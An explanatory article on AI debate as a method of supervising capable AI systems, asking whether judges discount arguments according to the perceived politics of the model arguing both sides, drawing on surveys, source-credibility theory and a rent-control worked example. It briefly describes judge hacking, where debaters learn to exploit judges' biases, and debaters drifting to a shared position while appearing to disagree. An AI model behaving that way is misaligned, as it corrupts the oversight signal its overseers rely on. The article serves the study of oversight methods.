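# Whether judges discount AI debate arguments by the perceived politics of the debating model

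## How one model comes to argue both sides, and where its politics could matter

AI debate is a procedure for supervising AI systems that may know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge may be a person or another language model (a system that produces text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude). The two debaters are often copies of a single model, and a judge may believe that this model, or the company that built it, leans left or right. On a political question, a judge who knows that the same model wrote both arguments may suspect that only one of them is sincere. The question is whether judges give some arguments less weight for that reason, and if so, which ones.

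### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the procedure as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. People can train a system by rating its outputs as long as they can tell a good output from a bad one. When the task is too complicated for that, their ratings stop being much use. The remedy was to set a second, equally capable system to finding the flaws, so that the person only has to follow the argument. In its simplest form the game runs like this:

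1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of objections until they reach a point that the judge can settle, rather than listing everything there is to know about both places. Whether this favours the truth depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They leave the question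 of where that holds to experiment.

In the original game, each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. Its three designers counted it as a strength that no debater has to lie. Most experimenters instead give each debater an assigned position, meaning one that somebody else chose for it, because they want a disagreement every time and want the judge to meet a real case for the wrong answer. The 2018 paper's own small trial, in which debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, also had one player assigned to be honest and the other to lie. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, randomly chose which debater would defend the correct answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus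 4.5 a true statement to defend and another copy a false one. Both copies wrote at the same time, for three turns of at most 100 words each, and the researchers also ran every debate with the order of the arguments swapped, in case judges favour whichever comes first or last.

### Why both debaters are often the same model

The game needs opponents of about equal strength. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may get away with lies that he cannot refute. Irving and colleagues point out that an easy solution is to give both debaters the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves). This also allows self-play, in which a system practises against itself and so always meets an equal opponent. Self-play has produced very strong programs for chess and Go.

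At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play two roles in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Alice solves a mathematics problem, and Bob criticises her solution. The roles differ only in their instructions, and each round of training updates the same weights using games played in both roles. Other researchers prompt one model twice without further training. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had one instance of OpenAI's GPT-4o argue that a claim was true and another argue that it was false, before human judges who could question either instance.

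When one model argues both sides of a debate, distrusting it gives a judge no reason to favour either side, whereas distrusting one of two human advocates gives the judge a reason, good or bad, to favour the other. To base a verdict on the model's reputation, the judge must also guess which side the model would choose for itself.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) write in *Confirmation bias* that the judge of a debate should ideally have no prior opinion and not know which side the model favours. In practice, judges may have already seen the model's answer or have a fair idea of what it would be. The researchers worried that a judge who thinks the model is usually right may defer to whichever side it seems to favour. Judges may also guess the model's side from its political reputation, but this could sway them in either direction, since many judges would count a model's politics against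 it.

### What the verdict is for

In the original proposal, the verdict is a training signal. After training, the system can give its answer and stop at step 2, without running the debate. Kenton and colleagues used verdicts as rewards. Their judge, a smaller model, gave eight independent verdicts on each game, so if six went to Alice, Alice's role earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob's earned 0.25. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also treats debate as a way to produce reward labels.

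A verdict can also be a decision that somebody acts on. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the 2018 proposal as a scheme for getting advice safely from highly capable systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a system is in use, the overseer is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

A reader who dismisses half of a debate because of the model's supposed politics makes one poor decision, but a judge who does so in training repeats the mistake, and the model learns from it. Carro and colleagues call it judge hacking when AI systems learn to exploit their judges' biases. If judges regularly penalized one side of political questions, debaters who were free to choose their answers, as in the 2018 design, would presumably learn to open with the answer that judges favor. Both might then choose the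 same side, leaving them nothing to debate.

To test whether opposition between debaters helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues gave the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and allowed it twice as much text per turn so that the judge read as much as in a debate. They meant this setup to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If people cannot tell true answers from false ones, that method teaches a model to sound truthful. Judges have often, though not always, been more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. In a consultancy, a judge who suspects political bias also has no opposing argument from the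 same source to compare with the one they read.

### Rent control, a question without an answer key

Most debate experiments use questions whose answers the researchers know. Michael and colleagues asked about the plots of science fiction stories that the judges had not read. Rahman and colleagues studied a politically charged subject, COVID-19, but used 121 claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers.

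Judges' errors are much easier to diagnose when the right answer is known. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments using a rhetorical trick, such as padding or professional jargon. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Because every story had a known culprit, and the tricks were sometimes on the culprit's side of the argument and sometimes on the other, the researchers could tell that the tricks swayed judges regardless of which side was right.

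Suppose one model with a reputation for leaning left argues both sides of a debate on whether a city should cap yearly rent increases. The debater for the cap argues that it keeps tenants from being priced out of their homes and gives them more equal bargaining power with landlords. The debater against it argues that a cap makes building and repairs less profitable, so the city ends up with fewer and shabbier flats, which harms people still looking for one. If the judge votes for the cap, we can't tell from the vote alone whether that side argued better or the judge dismissed the other side before reading it properly.

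The verdict can't be checked against a correct answer. Evidence might settle the factual parts of the dispute, such as how far a cap reduces building. But people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about who won, because the verdict also depends on how they weigh the security of a family that already has a flat against the chances of one still looking.

Such questions are among the reasons for wanting debate. Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgments among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed, since there are no answers to train on directly, and they add that accuracy is hard to measure there. Irving and colleagues thought it easy to believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion.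 Similar concerns led Irving and Askell (2019) to call for psychological experiments in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. A post introducing that essay, *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, warns that problems on the human side may appear only in realistic settings, such as discussion of value-laden questions.

A skew of this kind can still be found. The 8.6 points came from comparing verdicts on different versions of the same debates, and that comparison would work without knowing the cause of the skew. But someone has to set it up deliberately, because a judge with a single debate on rent control, or a developer with many verdicts from training, sees only who won.

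### What the judge might do

A model's perceived slant is the political lean that people attribute to it. If people see the model as left-leaning, the case for the cap is the matching side and the case against it is the opposing side. Judges could plausibly react in at least three ways, which lead to different verdicts.

The judge may take the argument for rent control as what the model "really thinks" and the argument against it as a strawman, a deliberately weak version of the opposing case. Discounting only the argument against moves the verdict towards rent control. The suspicion has some basis. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to stick to a consistent line, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position while appearing to disagree. But a model trained with rewards for winning in both roles earns less reward for a weak argument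 in either role. Whether a strawman is likely therefore depends a good deal on how the debaters were prepared, which the judge usually can't know.

A judge who thinks of the model as a partisan may instead distrust everything it writes. They might suspect that even its case against rent control leaves out the most damaging objection. A judge who applies this blanket discount to both sides will learn little from the debate and mostly vote for whatever they believed beforehand.

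The judge may instead be more impressed by the side that opposes the model's perceived politics, reasoning that if even a left-leaning model can make a strong case against rent control, there must be something in it. This against-lean credit moves the verdict away from the cap. Both this judge and one who finds the matching side sincere treat the model's position as evidence about the model, even though the position was assigned. Theories of source credibility differ on which reaction to expect. Different judges could also react in opposite ways, so the average verdict might look fair even if many individual verdicts were not.

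### Actual lean, perceived slant and the quality of the argument

A model's actual lean is the side it tends to take when someone asks it directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) offer one way to measure it in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They asked four models 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, five times each, and took each model's most frequent answer as its stance. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model failed to keep its stance, which left 145. They describe the method as relatively weak, and it doesn't establish whether a model holds beliefs in the way that people do, but it does show which side a model's answers favor and how consistently.

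Perceived slant is what people believe about a model's politics. That belief may reflect the model's actual lean, or it may come from a news story, the public image of the company's chief executive, or the judge's own politics. A model with no measurable lean on rent control can still have a strong reputation for one, and a judge who discounts its arguments because of its perceived politics is responding to that reputation.

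The two arguments can also differ in quality, meaning whether their facts are right and whether they answer the other side's best objection. Some of this difference can be unrelated to politics, because some positions are easier to defend. Quality can also depend on the model's actual lean, though the direction of the effect is not obvious. In the same experiments by Carro and colleagues, models won more often when defending their own stance, but another model, comparing single arguments with authorship hidden, rated those against the writing model's stance as clearer and more relevant.

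Suppose 60 out of 100 judges vote for the cap. The model may have argued that side better because of its actual lean, the case for the cap may be stronger, or the judges may have favoured it from the start. They may also have dismissed the other side as a strawman because of the model's perceived politics. Only this last explanation is a discount for perceived slant, and we can't distinguish it from the others using the vote count alone. To isolate it, an experiment would have to keep the debate text the same and change only what the judges believe about the model's politics. No published experiment appears to have done this with one model arguing both sides. The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from surveys of how people see the politics of language models, theories of source credibility, studies of people and newspapers that argue assigned or unexpected positions, experiments that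 change what users believe about a chatbot, debate experiments run for other purposes, and tests of model judges that learn who wrote an argument.

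## Surveys of whether people see language models as politically slanted

A judge can discount a model's arguments because of its politics only if they think the model has a political slant. They might get that impression from its writing, or from what they have heard about the model and the company behind it. In the largest study so far, which looked at the writing, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford and Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and asked 10,007 Americans whether the answers were slanted.

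### Answers rated without the model's name

The questions covered subjects such as school vouchers, gun control, tariffs and birthright citizenship, and raters compared the answers in pairs. They said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The researchers collected 180,126 judgements, 18 per rater.

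Raters saw "anonymized results", according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), so they did not know which model had written which answer. Any slant they saw must have come from the text rather than a brand name.

Raters saw a good deal of political slant in language models, nearly all of it to the left. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, raters thought almost all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. The two groups therefore differed much more in how strong a slant they saw than in its direction.

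Perceived slant also varied a lot between models. Raters saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models, taken together, as in Google's, which they rated close to neutral. Fox Business reports that raters saw OpenAI's o3 as leaning towards the Democrats on 27 of 30 topics and neutral on the other three, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as neutral on 21, leaning towards the Democrats on six and towards the Republicans on three. A judge who assumes that "AI" leans left would be relying on an average that describes some models poorly.

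In one answer that raters considered left-leaning, a model built by the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty because executed people get no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. In a debate, raising those points would be the opponent's job. The raters judged the models' default answers, whereas a debater argues an assigned position. An argument for capping rents will look left-leaning whichever model wrote it, so a judge can't infer from it which side the model would take if asked.

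A judge who has used the model before may still remember how it usually answers. They may also notice differences in tone, such as a warm case for the cap and a grudging case against it. Removing the model's name would not remove these clues, which limits what blinding can achieve. However, the researchers asked their raters to look for bias, and a judge who is busy following an argument about housing supply may notice less.

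### Changing the instructions changes the perceived slant

The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Raters then saw less left-leaning slant, and the Polarization Research Lab reports that the change was especially large among Republicans. The neutral answers contained more words like "balance" and "complex". One Google model's answer on the death penalty now included strong arguments for both sides and a note that the states remain divided. Raters thought the neutral answers were better and, according to Harrison, were more inclined to trust them and to consider using the model.

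The model was the same in both conditions, so much of the perceived slant must come from the wording of the answers. Debaters can't reduce it by presenting both sides evenly, though, because their job is to argue for one side.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round covering the major models released by late summer 2025. Raters again saw a noticeable left-wing slant in all of them except Gemini. Considered separately, Democratic raters saw the slant in three of the five main models. Republicans and Democrats each rated the quality of answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other party did, but both parties and independents gave much higher ratings to answers they considered unslanted.

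The same people judged both slant and quality, so this result doesn't establish that perceived slant makes people think less of an argument. A reader who finds an answer poor for some other reason may well call it slanted. The comparison also concerns the slant of a single answer, so it doesn't show how people treat an even-handed argument, or one from the other side, once they have decided that its author is partisan.

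### Whether the models have a consistent lean to perceive

Most of the models in those ratings are now out of date. The Washington Post has since tested newer ones by classifying the arguments in their answers. *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, published by The Decoder, summarises the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Even Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Arya, which the company Gab offers as a conservative alternative, leaned left more often than not. The test measured the content of the answers rather than readers' perceptions of them, but the pattern is close to what the raters described a year earlier, so people who formed their impression of ChatGPT or Gemini in 2025 would have had little reason to change it.

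In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give a reason to be careful about assigning a model a single political label. They asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer questions from a large voter survey, so that they could place the models on the same scales as politicians, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because strong positions in opposite directions cancelled out. The same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another.

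The method may explain part of the difference from the other results. A model that has to choose between "Yay", "Nay" and "Abstain" can't hedge, and the researchers told it to answer as a legislator, a judge or a voter (though they got broadly similar results without those roles). Still, a general reputation for leaning left is weak evidence of how a model would answer on rent control, so a judge who relies on it may be wrong about which side is the sincere one.

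### How many people have an opinion beforehand

People who have just read a pair of political answers can say which way the answers lean, but far fewer seem to have a firm opinion before reading them. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) asked Americans whether chatbots are fair or biased on political questions, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were not sure.

Only 23% of adults had used a chatbot at the time. More than a year later, 53% of people said in Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (2025) that they never use language models to inform themselves about politics, and 14% said they do so several times a week. People who use chatbots only for tasks like recipes and spreadsheets have had little opportunity to notice a political slant.

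More recent evidence also suggests that opinions are weakly held. In the control group of an experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), most people had no strong view of the political bias of language models, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026), pollsters recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions aloud in March and April 2026. When asked about strong feelings towards six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, most people had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart.

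None of these pollsters appears to have asked people to place ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on a scale from left to right, which would be the most useful question for predicting how a judge will react. The closest recent figure comes from The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), in which 57% of American voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. That figure covers distrust over factual mistakes as well as political bias, and it doesn't show which way voters think AI leans. If such distrust affects a debate at all, it would more likely lead judges to discount all AI arguments than only those from models they place on one political side.

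These surveys sampled the public, and the judges in a real debate procedure may be different. A developer would probably hire people who often use language models, or experts in the subject of the debate. Such judges are more likely than the public to know how a model tends to respond and to have followed news about the company that made it.

### Where the reputations come from

In July 2025, the White House announced President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" ("woke" means roughly "socially progressive"). That December, Reuters reported that the US would require AI vendors to measure political bias in order to sell to the federal government. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite both as signs that language models are being drawn into party politics. In 2023, Musk had already blamed "woke" training data for a left-wing bias in AI. Conservative organisations make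 similar complaints, and the president of the Media Research Center, which conducts its own studies of chatbots, told Fox News that chatbots are "the next phase of media bias".

Criticism from the left has been different. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention prominent Democrats who worry that models reproduce racial and gender biases from human-created data. Left-wing organisers have also started "QuitGPT", a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, in response to political donations by AI companies and their executives. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* also cites the influence Musk had within the federal government and the $40 million Amazon paid to license a documentary about Melania Trump. These complaints concern what the companies and their owners do, so a person could accept all of them without thinking that the chatbot's answers lean right.

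OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to show that their models are fair by publishing tests in which a language model scores their models' answers to political prompts. OpenAI distinguishes five kinds of bias, while Anthropic scores "even-handedness" and has released its test for others to use. Hall, who discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters, considers these tests serious work but objects that each company's own models do the grading, and he doubts that the public will trust companies to grade themselves. He and his colleagues also found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans, so a good score doesn't establish that human judges will see a model as neutral.

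### When the company and the wording point in different directions

Opinions of the developers have become more partisan, but in the opposite direction from what the answers would suggest. Axios (2026) reports from its annual poll of company reputations with Harris that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, had a gap of one point. John Gerzema, the head of the polling firm, said that people had long seen big technology companies as progressive, but that every AI firm in the poll except Anthropic had shifted to the right.

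Republicans think better of OpenAI than Democrats do, according to the poll, even though they saw more left-wing slant in the text from its models. This makes it hard to assume that people simply transfer their impression of the answers to the company, or the other way round. However, a reputation score doesn't measure perceived slant, and Republicans may admire OpenAI as a successful American business while still finding ChatGPT's answers left-wing.

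Grok is a similar case. In the second round of ratings, readers who didn't know where the answers came from judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. When Slingshot's pollsters named both Grok and its owner, people's opinions of Grok depended mostly on how they already felt about Musk. Asking about Musk's ownership made that result likely, and the pollsters weren't asking about political slant. Still, some readers might expect Grok to lean right but find its unlabelled answers left-wing.

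The evidence that people see slant in the wording is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they attach it to a particular model or company. Judges in a debate experiment may thus disagree about which way a model leans. Suppose an OpenAI model argues both sides of the rent control question. A judge who remembers ChatGPT's usual answers might expect it to favour the cap, while one who thinks first of the executives' donations might expect it to favour landlords and oppose the cap. If both discount the side they think is insincere, their votes could cancel out, so each judge would have to say beforehand which side they expect the model to favour.

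## What theories of source credibility predict when one source argues both sides

If a judge believes that the model behind both debaters leans left, the effect on the verdict depends on how that belief changes the judge's reading of each argument. Psychologists and economists have offered several accounts of this, mostly for sources that take one position, such as a newspaper columnist or a president's adviser. When one source argues both positions, some of the predictions change, and one should disappear.

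### Weighing two arguments

A simple weighting formula makes the accounts easier to compare. In the debate on rent control, the left side argues for the cap and the right side argues against it. The judge starts with some confidence that the left side deserves to win, and each argument then moves that confidence:

final log-odds for the left side = prior log-odds + a_L × e_L − a_R × e_R

Here e is the strength of each side's argument and a is the weight the judge gives it. A weight of 1 means the judge takes the argument at face value, and 0 means the judge ignores it. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 45% confidence (odds of 45 to 55) is log-odds of about −0.20, and 50% confidence is log-odds of zero. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, which is how Bayes' rule combines independent evidence.

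Suppose the judge starts at 45% and the left side has a slightly stronger argument, with e_L = 1.25 and e_R = 1.0. Taken at face value, the case for the cap multiplies the odds in its favour by about 3.5, and the case against divides them by about 2.7. Now suppose distrust lowers one or both weights to 0.72, which is only an illustrative number, though it matches the 28% loss of persuasion that DiGiuseppe and Robison found in their chatbot experiment.

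| Weight on the left side | Weight on the right side | Final log-odds | Confidence in the left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 49.5% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 0.72 | 1 | −0.30 | 42.5% |

When one source argues both sides, a judge can give less weight to its arguments on both sides (a blanket discount) or on only one (a one-sided discount). A blanket discount moves the verdict towards the judge's prior, while a one-sided discount moves it towards the side whose arguments were not discounted.

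A blanket discount has a much smaller effect than a one-sided discount. It removes 28% of the gap between the two arguments, or 0.07 in log-odds, while a one-sided discount removes 28% of a whole argument, which is 0.28 or 0.35 depending on which argument is discounted. If the arguments were equally strong, a blanket discount would change nothing. It can still change the winner, as it does in the example, but only to the side that the judge favoured beforehand.

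The same distrust has a larger effect in a consultancy. An adviser who argued only for the cap would bring this judge to 74% at full weight and 67% at a weight of 0.72. In the debate, distrust also weakens the case against the cap, so the two losses nearly cancel.

The formula leaves out some of what happens in a debate. A good rebuttal weakens the other side's argument, so the two strengths aren't independent. Judges may also struggle to separate an argument's strength from their opinion of its author. But most of the theories can be read as claims about which of the four quantities a judge changes, and in which direction.

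### Distrust of the source as a whole

In 1953 the psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley divided a speaker's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is whether listeners think the speaker knows the truth, and trustworthiness is whether they think the speaker is willing to tell it. A judge could easily rate a language model high on expertise and low on trustworthiness.

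An earlier experiment from the same research programme supports treating distrust as a change in the weight given to arguments. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students articles on four controversial topics and varied only the name at the end. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The net share of cases in which opinions moved towards the article's conclusion, after subtracting changes in the opposite direction, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students answered about as many factual questions correctly in both cases (84.0% and 81.5%), so they had apparently taken in the distrusted sources' arguments but given them less weight.

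If trustworthiness belongs to the source, the theory predicts that judges will discount both debaters equally, because both are the same source. Hovland and Weiss wrote two versions of every article, but each student read only one, so no student saw *Pravda* argue both for and against the submarine. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people would distrust both versions equally.

The students' scepticism also faded over the following weeks, as they began to forget which source had written what. A debate judge decides straight after reading, when the discount should be near its largest.

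How much a source's reputation matters also depends on how closely people read. Chaiken (1980) distinguishes systematic processing, in which people work through a message's content, from heuristic processing, in which they rely on something easier to assess, such as who the speaker is. A judge with ten minutes to follow an argument about housing supply has less need to rely on the speaker's identity than someone scrolling past a chatbot's answer, but a tired judge with forty debates to get through may well do so.

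Some listeners may correct for a source's bias instead of giving its estimate less weight. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to value used cars using estimates from friends of the buyer, friends of the seller and neutral sources. The results fitted a formula in which a source's bias shifts the value people infer from its estimate, and a separate term sets the estimate's weight. If the seller's friend puts a car at $5,000, a listener might read that as $4,600 and then give the corrected figure considerable weight.

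A judge who corrects for a left-wing bias would assume that the model has overstated the case for the cap and understated the case against it. Both corrections favour the right. Lowering e_L by 0.15 and raising e_R by the same amount (again, illustrative numbers) brings the judge in the example down to 44%. So a judge who treats the model as equally biased in everything it writes can still tilt the verdict, provided they think they know the direction of the bias. Birnbaum and Stegner also found that expertise amplifies the effect of a source's bias, so judges might make bigger corrections for a model they consider very capable.

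### Distrust of the unwelcome side

The accounts so far assume that the judge wants to reach the right answer. In *Attitude change*, Wood (2000) lists an accurate understanding of reality as only one of three central motives for changing an attitude or resisting change. The others are concerns about oneself and concerns about other people, including the rewards and punishments they can provide. For example, a judge who has campaigned for rent control may dislike finding merit in the case against it.

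According to theories of motivated reasoning, people process agreeable information quickly but stop to think about information that clashes with what they already feel. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013) write in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* that people who stop may argue back, question whether the information is valid, or recall reasons for their existing view. In a related defence called source derogation, people resist a message by lowering their opinion of the speaker.

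The Yale results show something similar. When an article carried a trusted name, 78.3% of students who already agreed with it thought the author had presented the facts fairly, compared with 57.9% of students who disagreed or had no opinion. Both groups saw the same articles and names, so the students' own opinions seem to have affected their view of the author. But this isn't a clean test of derogation, because the second group includes undecided students, who had no view to defend.

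It is harder for judges to discredit a model that also wrote the argument they like, because calling the model dishonest undermines both arguments. To reject only one, a judge needs a reason to think the model is unreliable on that side alone. A reputation for leaning left provides such a reason whichever side the judge prefers. A supporter of the cap can dismiss the case against it as a strawman. An opponent can dismiss the case for it as propaganda and treat the case against it as an honest admission.

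Motivated reasoning therefore predicts a one-sided discount whose direction depends on the judge's politics more than on the model's. In the worked example, supporters of the cap would end at 58% and opponents at 42.5%. With equal numbers of each, the average would be about 50%, close to the 51% that full weights produce, even though every individual verdict had moved by seven points or more. (Real supporters and opponents would also start from different priors, which would widen the gap between them.)

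The same behaviour can be rational. In Cohen and colleagues' mathematical model, a biased pundit alters information about a political candidate to sway trusting voters, who take it at face value. Suspicious voters realise what the pundit is doing. If a suspicious voter shares the pundit's goals, the voter can safely act as though the information were correct. If the pundit's goals are unknown, the voter may discount the information or ignore it. If the pundit's goals are the opposite of the voter's, the voter can rationally support a candidate more after the pundit attacks that candidate.

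A conservative judge could likewise count a left-leaning model's enthusiasm for the cap as a reason to oppose it, but only if the judge believes that the model pursues its politics despite its instructions. The pundit chooses a message to serve the pundit's own goals, whereas a debater has an assigned position and often a reward for winning with it.

### Expected and unexpected positions

Attribution theory starts with listeners asking why somebody said something. Wood's *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978) sets out the version she developed with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. In their example, a lawyer running for mayor gives a speech on whether the town's main employer should stop polluting a river quickly, at some financial risk, or gradually. If he has previously worked for environmental groups, listeners may suspect a knowledge bias, meaning that he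 believes what he says but has a skewed view of the facts. If he is speaking to environmentalists, they may suspect a reporting bias, meaning that he is saying what the audience wants to hear.

When the lawyer takes the side people would expect given these pressures, listeners can explain his speech without the facts about the river, so they discount it. When he takes the opposite side, the pressures can't explain his speech, so the facts seem a more likely cause. Harold Kelley called these the discounting and augmentation principles. Applied to politics, augmentation produces against-lean credit, a weight above 1 in the formula. If the judge gave the case against the cap a weight of 1.28, confidence in the left side would fall from 51% to 44%.

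This credit has a limit that matters for political reputations. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) argue in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* that people trust a speaker who gives up a personal advantage, because honesty is the obvious explanation. A speaker who argues against their own group's interests may seem honest, but may also seem disloyal. Their experiments suggest that this surprises listeners without increasing their trust, and leads them to examine the argument more closely. A model has no financial stake in a policy such as rent control, so its supposed politics resemble group membership more than self-interest. Judges might therefore read an unexpected argument from it more carefully, which would help a good argument and hurt a bad one.

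Economists reach a similar conclusion about unexpected advice without assuming anything about trust or loyalty. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, showed that a rational decision maker with imperfect advice should sometimes seek out a biased source. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, where a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

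Suppose an adviser who likes rent control recommends a cap in 95 of every 100 cities where it would do good and in 70 of every 100 where it would do harm. A recommendation for a cap therefore multiplies the odds that it would do good by only about 1.4 (95/70). The adviser advises against a cap in 5 of every 100 cities where it would do good and in 30 of every 100 where it would do harm, so advice against a cap multiplies the odds of harm by six. A neutral adviser who is right 80% of the time would change the odds by a factor of four, whichever way the advice went.

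If someone else chooses the adviser's position, that position carries no information about rent control. An adviser told to argue against the cap does so in all 100 cities where it would do good and in all 100 where it would do harm, so the factor is one and its logarithm is zero. Attribution theory leads to the same conclusion, because the instruction fully explains why the adviser took that position. A judge who knows that the positions were assigned should therefore give an adviser no extra credit for arguing against its lean.

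The economic models depend on the adviser's freedom to choose what to report. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an adviser who shares the leader's politics, a better informed but more biased adviser, or both. As the better informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better to stop listening to the politically aligned one, because this keeps the better informed adviser truthful. The leader can influence truthfulness only because the advisers decide what to report. A debater with an assigned position cannot choose which side to argue, which is the most important part of that decision.

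Judges may fail to take the assignment into account, and experiments on human speakers bear on how often that happens. Knowledge bias is also one of two things that an assignment doesn't remove. Reporting pressures apply to both debaters because both are under instructions, but a model whose training text covered tenants' hardships better than landlords' costs might write a thin case against the cap even when arguing as well as it can.

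The other is the quality of the argument. A judge might think that a left-leaning model normally writes poor arguments against rent control, so if it produces a good one, the underlying case must be strong. The judge is then giving credit for a better performance than expected, which makes sense only if the model's lean affects how well it argues an assigned position. Carro and colleagues found mixed results on whether it does.

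### When the opposing argument looks weak

A weak argument can sometimes hurt the side it supports. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the example of a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. The testimony points slightly towards guilt, but a juror may become more convinced that the defendant is innocent, reasoning that a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have presented it.

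Barnett and colleagues express this reasoning as a formula. The listener assumes the speaker wants both to be accurate and to persuade, and a parameter β sets how much persuasion matters. At β = 0, the speaker aims only to inform. When β is high, the listener expects the strongest available evidence and treats its absence as evidence against the speaker's claim.

An experiment tested the idea with a game modelled on a courtroom. Two contestants could see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, but the judge could not. One contestant would gain if the judge decided that the average length was above five inches, and the other if the judge decided that it was below. Each could reveal one stick. If the contestant arguing for "longer" reveals a six-inch stick, it is very weak evidence for "longer", and the judge may wonder why the contestant didn't reveal a longer one.

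Of the 723 participants, 485 had said beforehand that they expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. After seeing a weak stick, these people moved away from the contestant's goal, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other 238 stayed at 50.1. The experiment is unusually close to AI debate because the judge knew that both contestants had assigned goals, although a stick's length is much easier to measure than the strength of an argument about housing.

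In the rent control debate, a judge who thinks the model tried equally hard on both sides should take a weak case against the cap as a sign that no better case exists. The verdict then moves further left than the weak case alone would justify. A judge who suspects a strawman can instead explain the missing arguments by assuming the model held them back.

Bayesian psychologists call this explaining away. In *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, Bhui and Gershman give the example of Avis, a car rental company that advertised that it was only number two and therefore tried harder. Second place normally suggests lower quality, but less so if the leader's popularity comes from its advertising budget. When they told participants that two fictitious companies advertised about equally, the share who became more likely to choose the second-placed company because of the slogan fell by 10 percentage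 points. In a debate, political bias can likewise explain away a poor argument.

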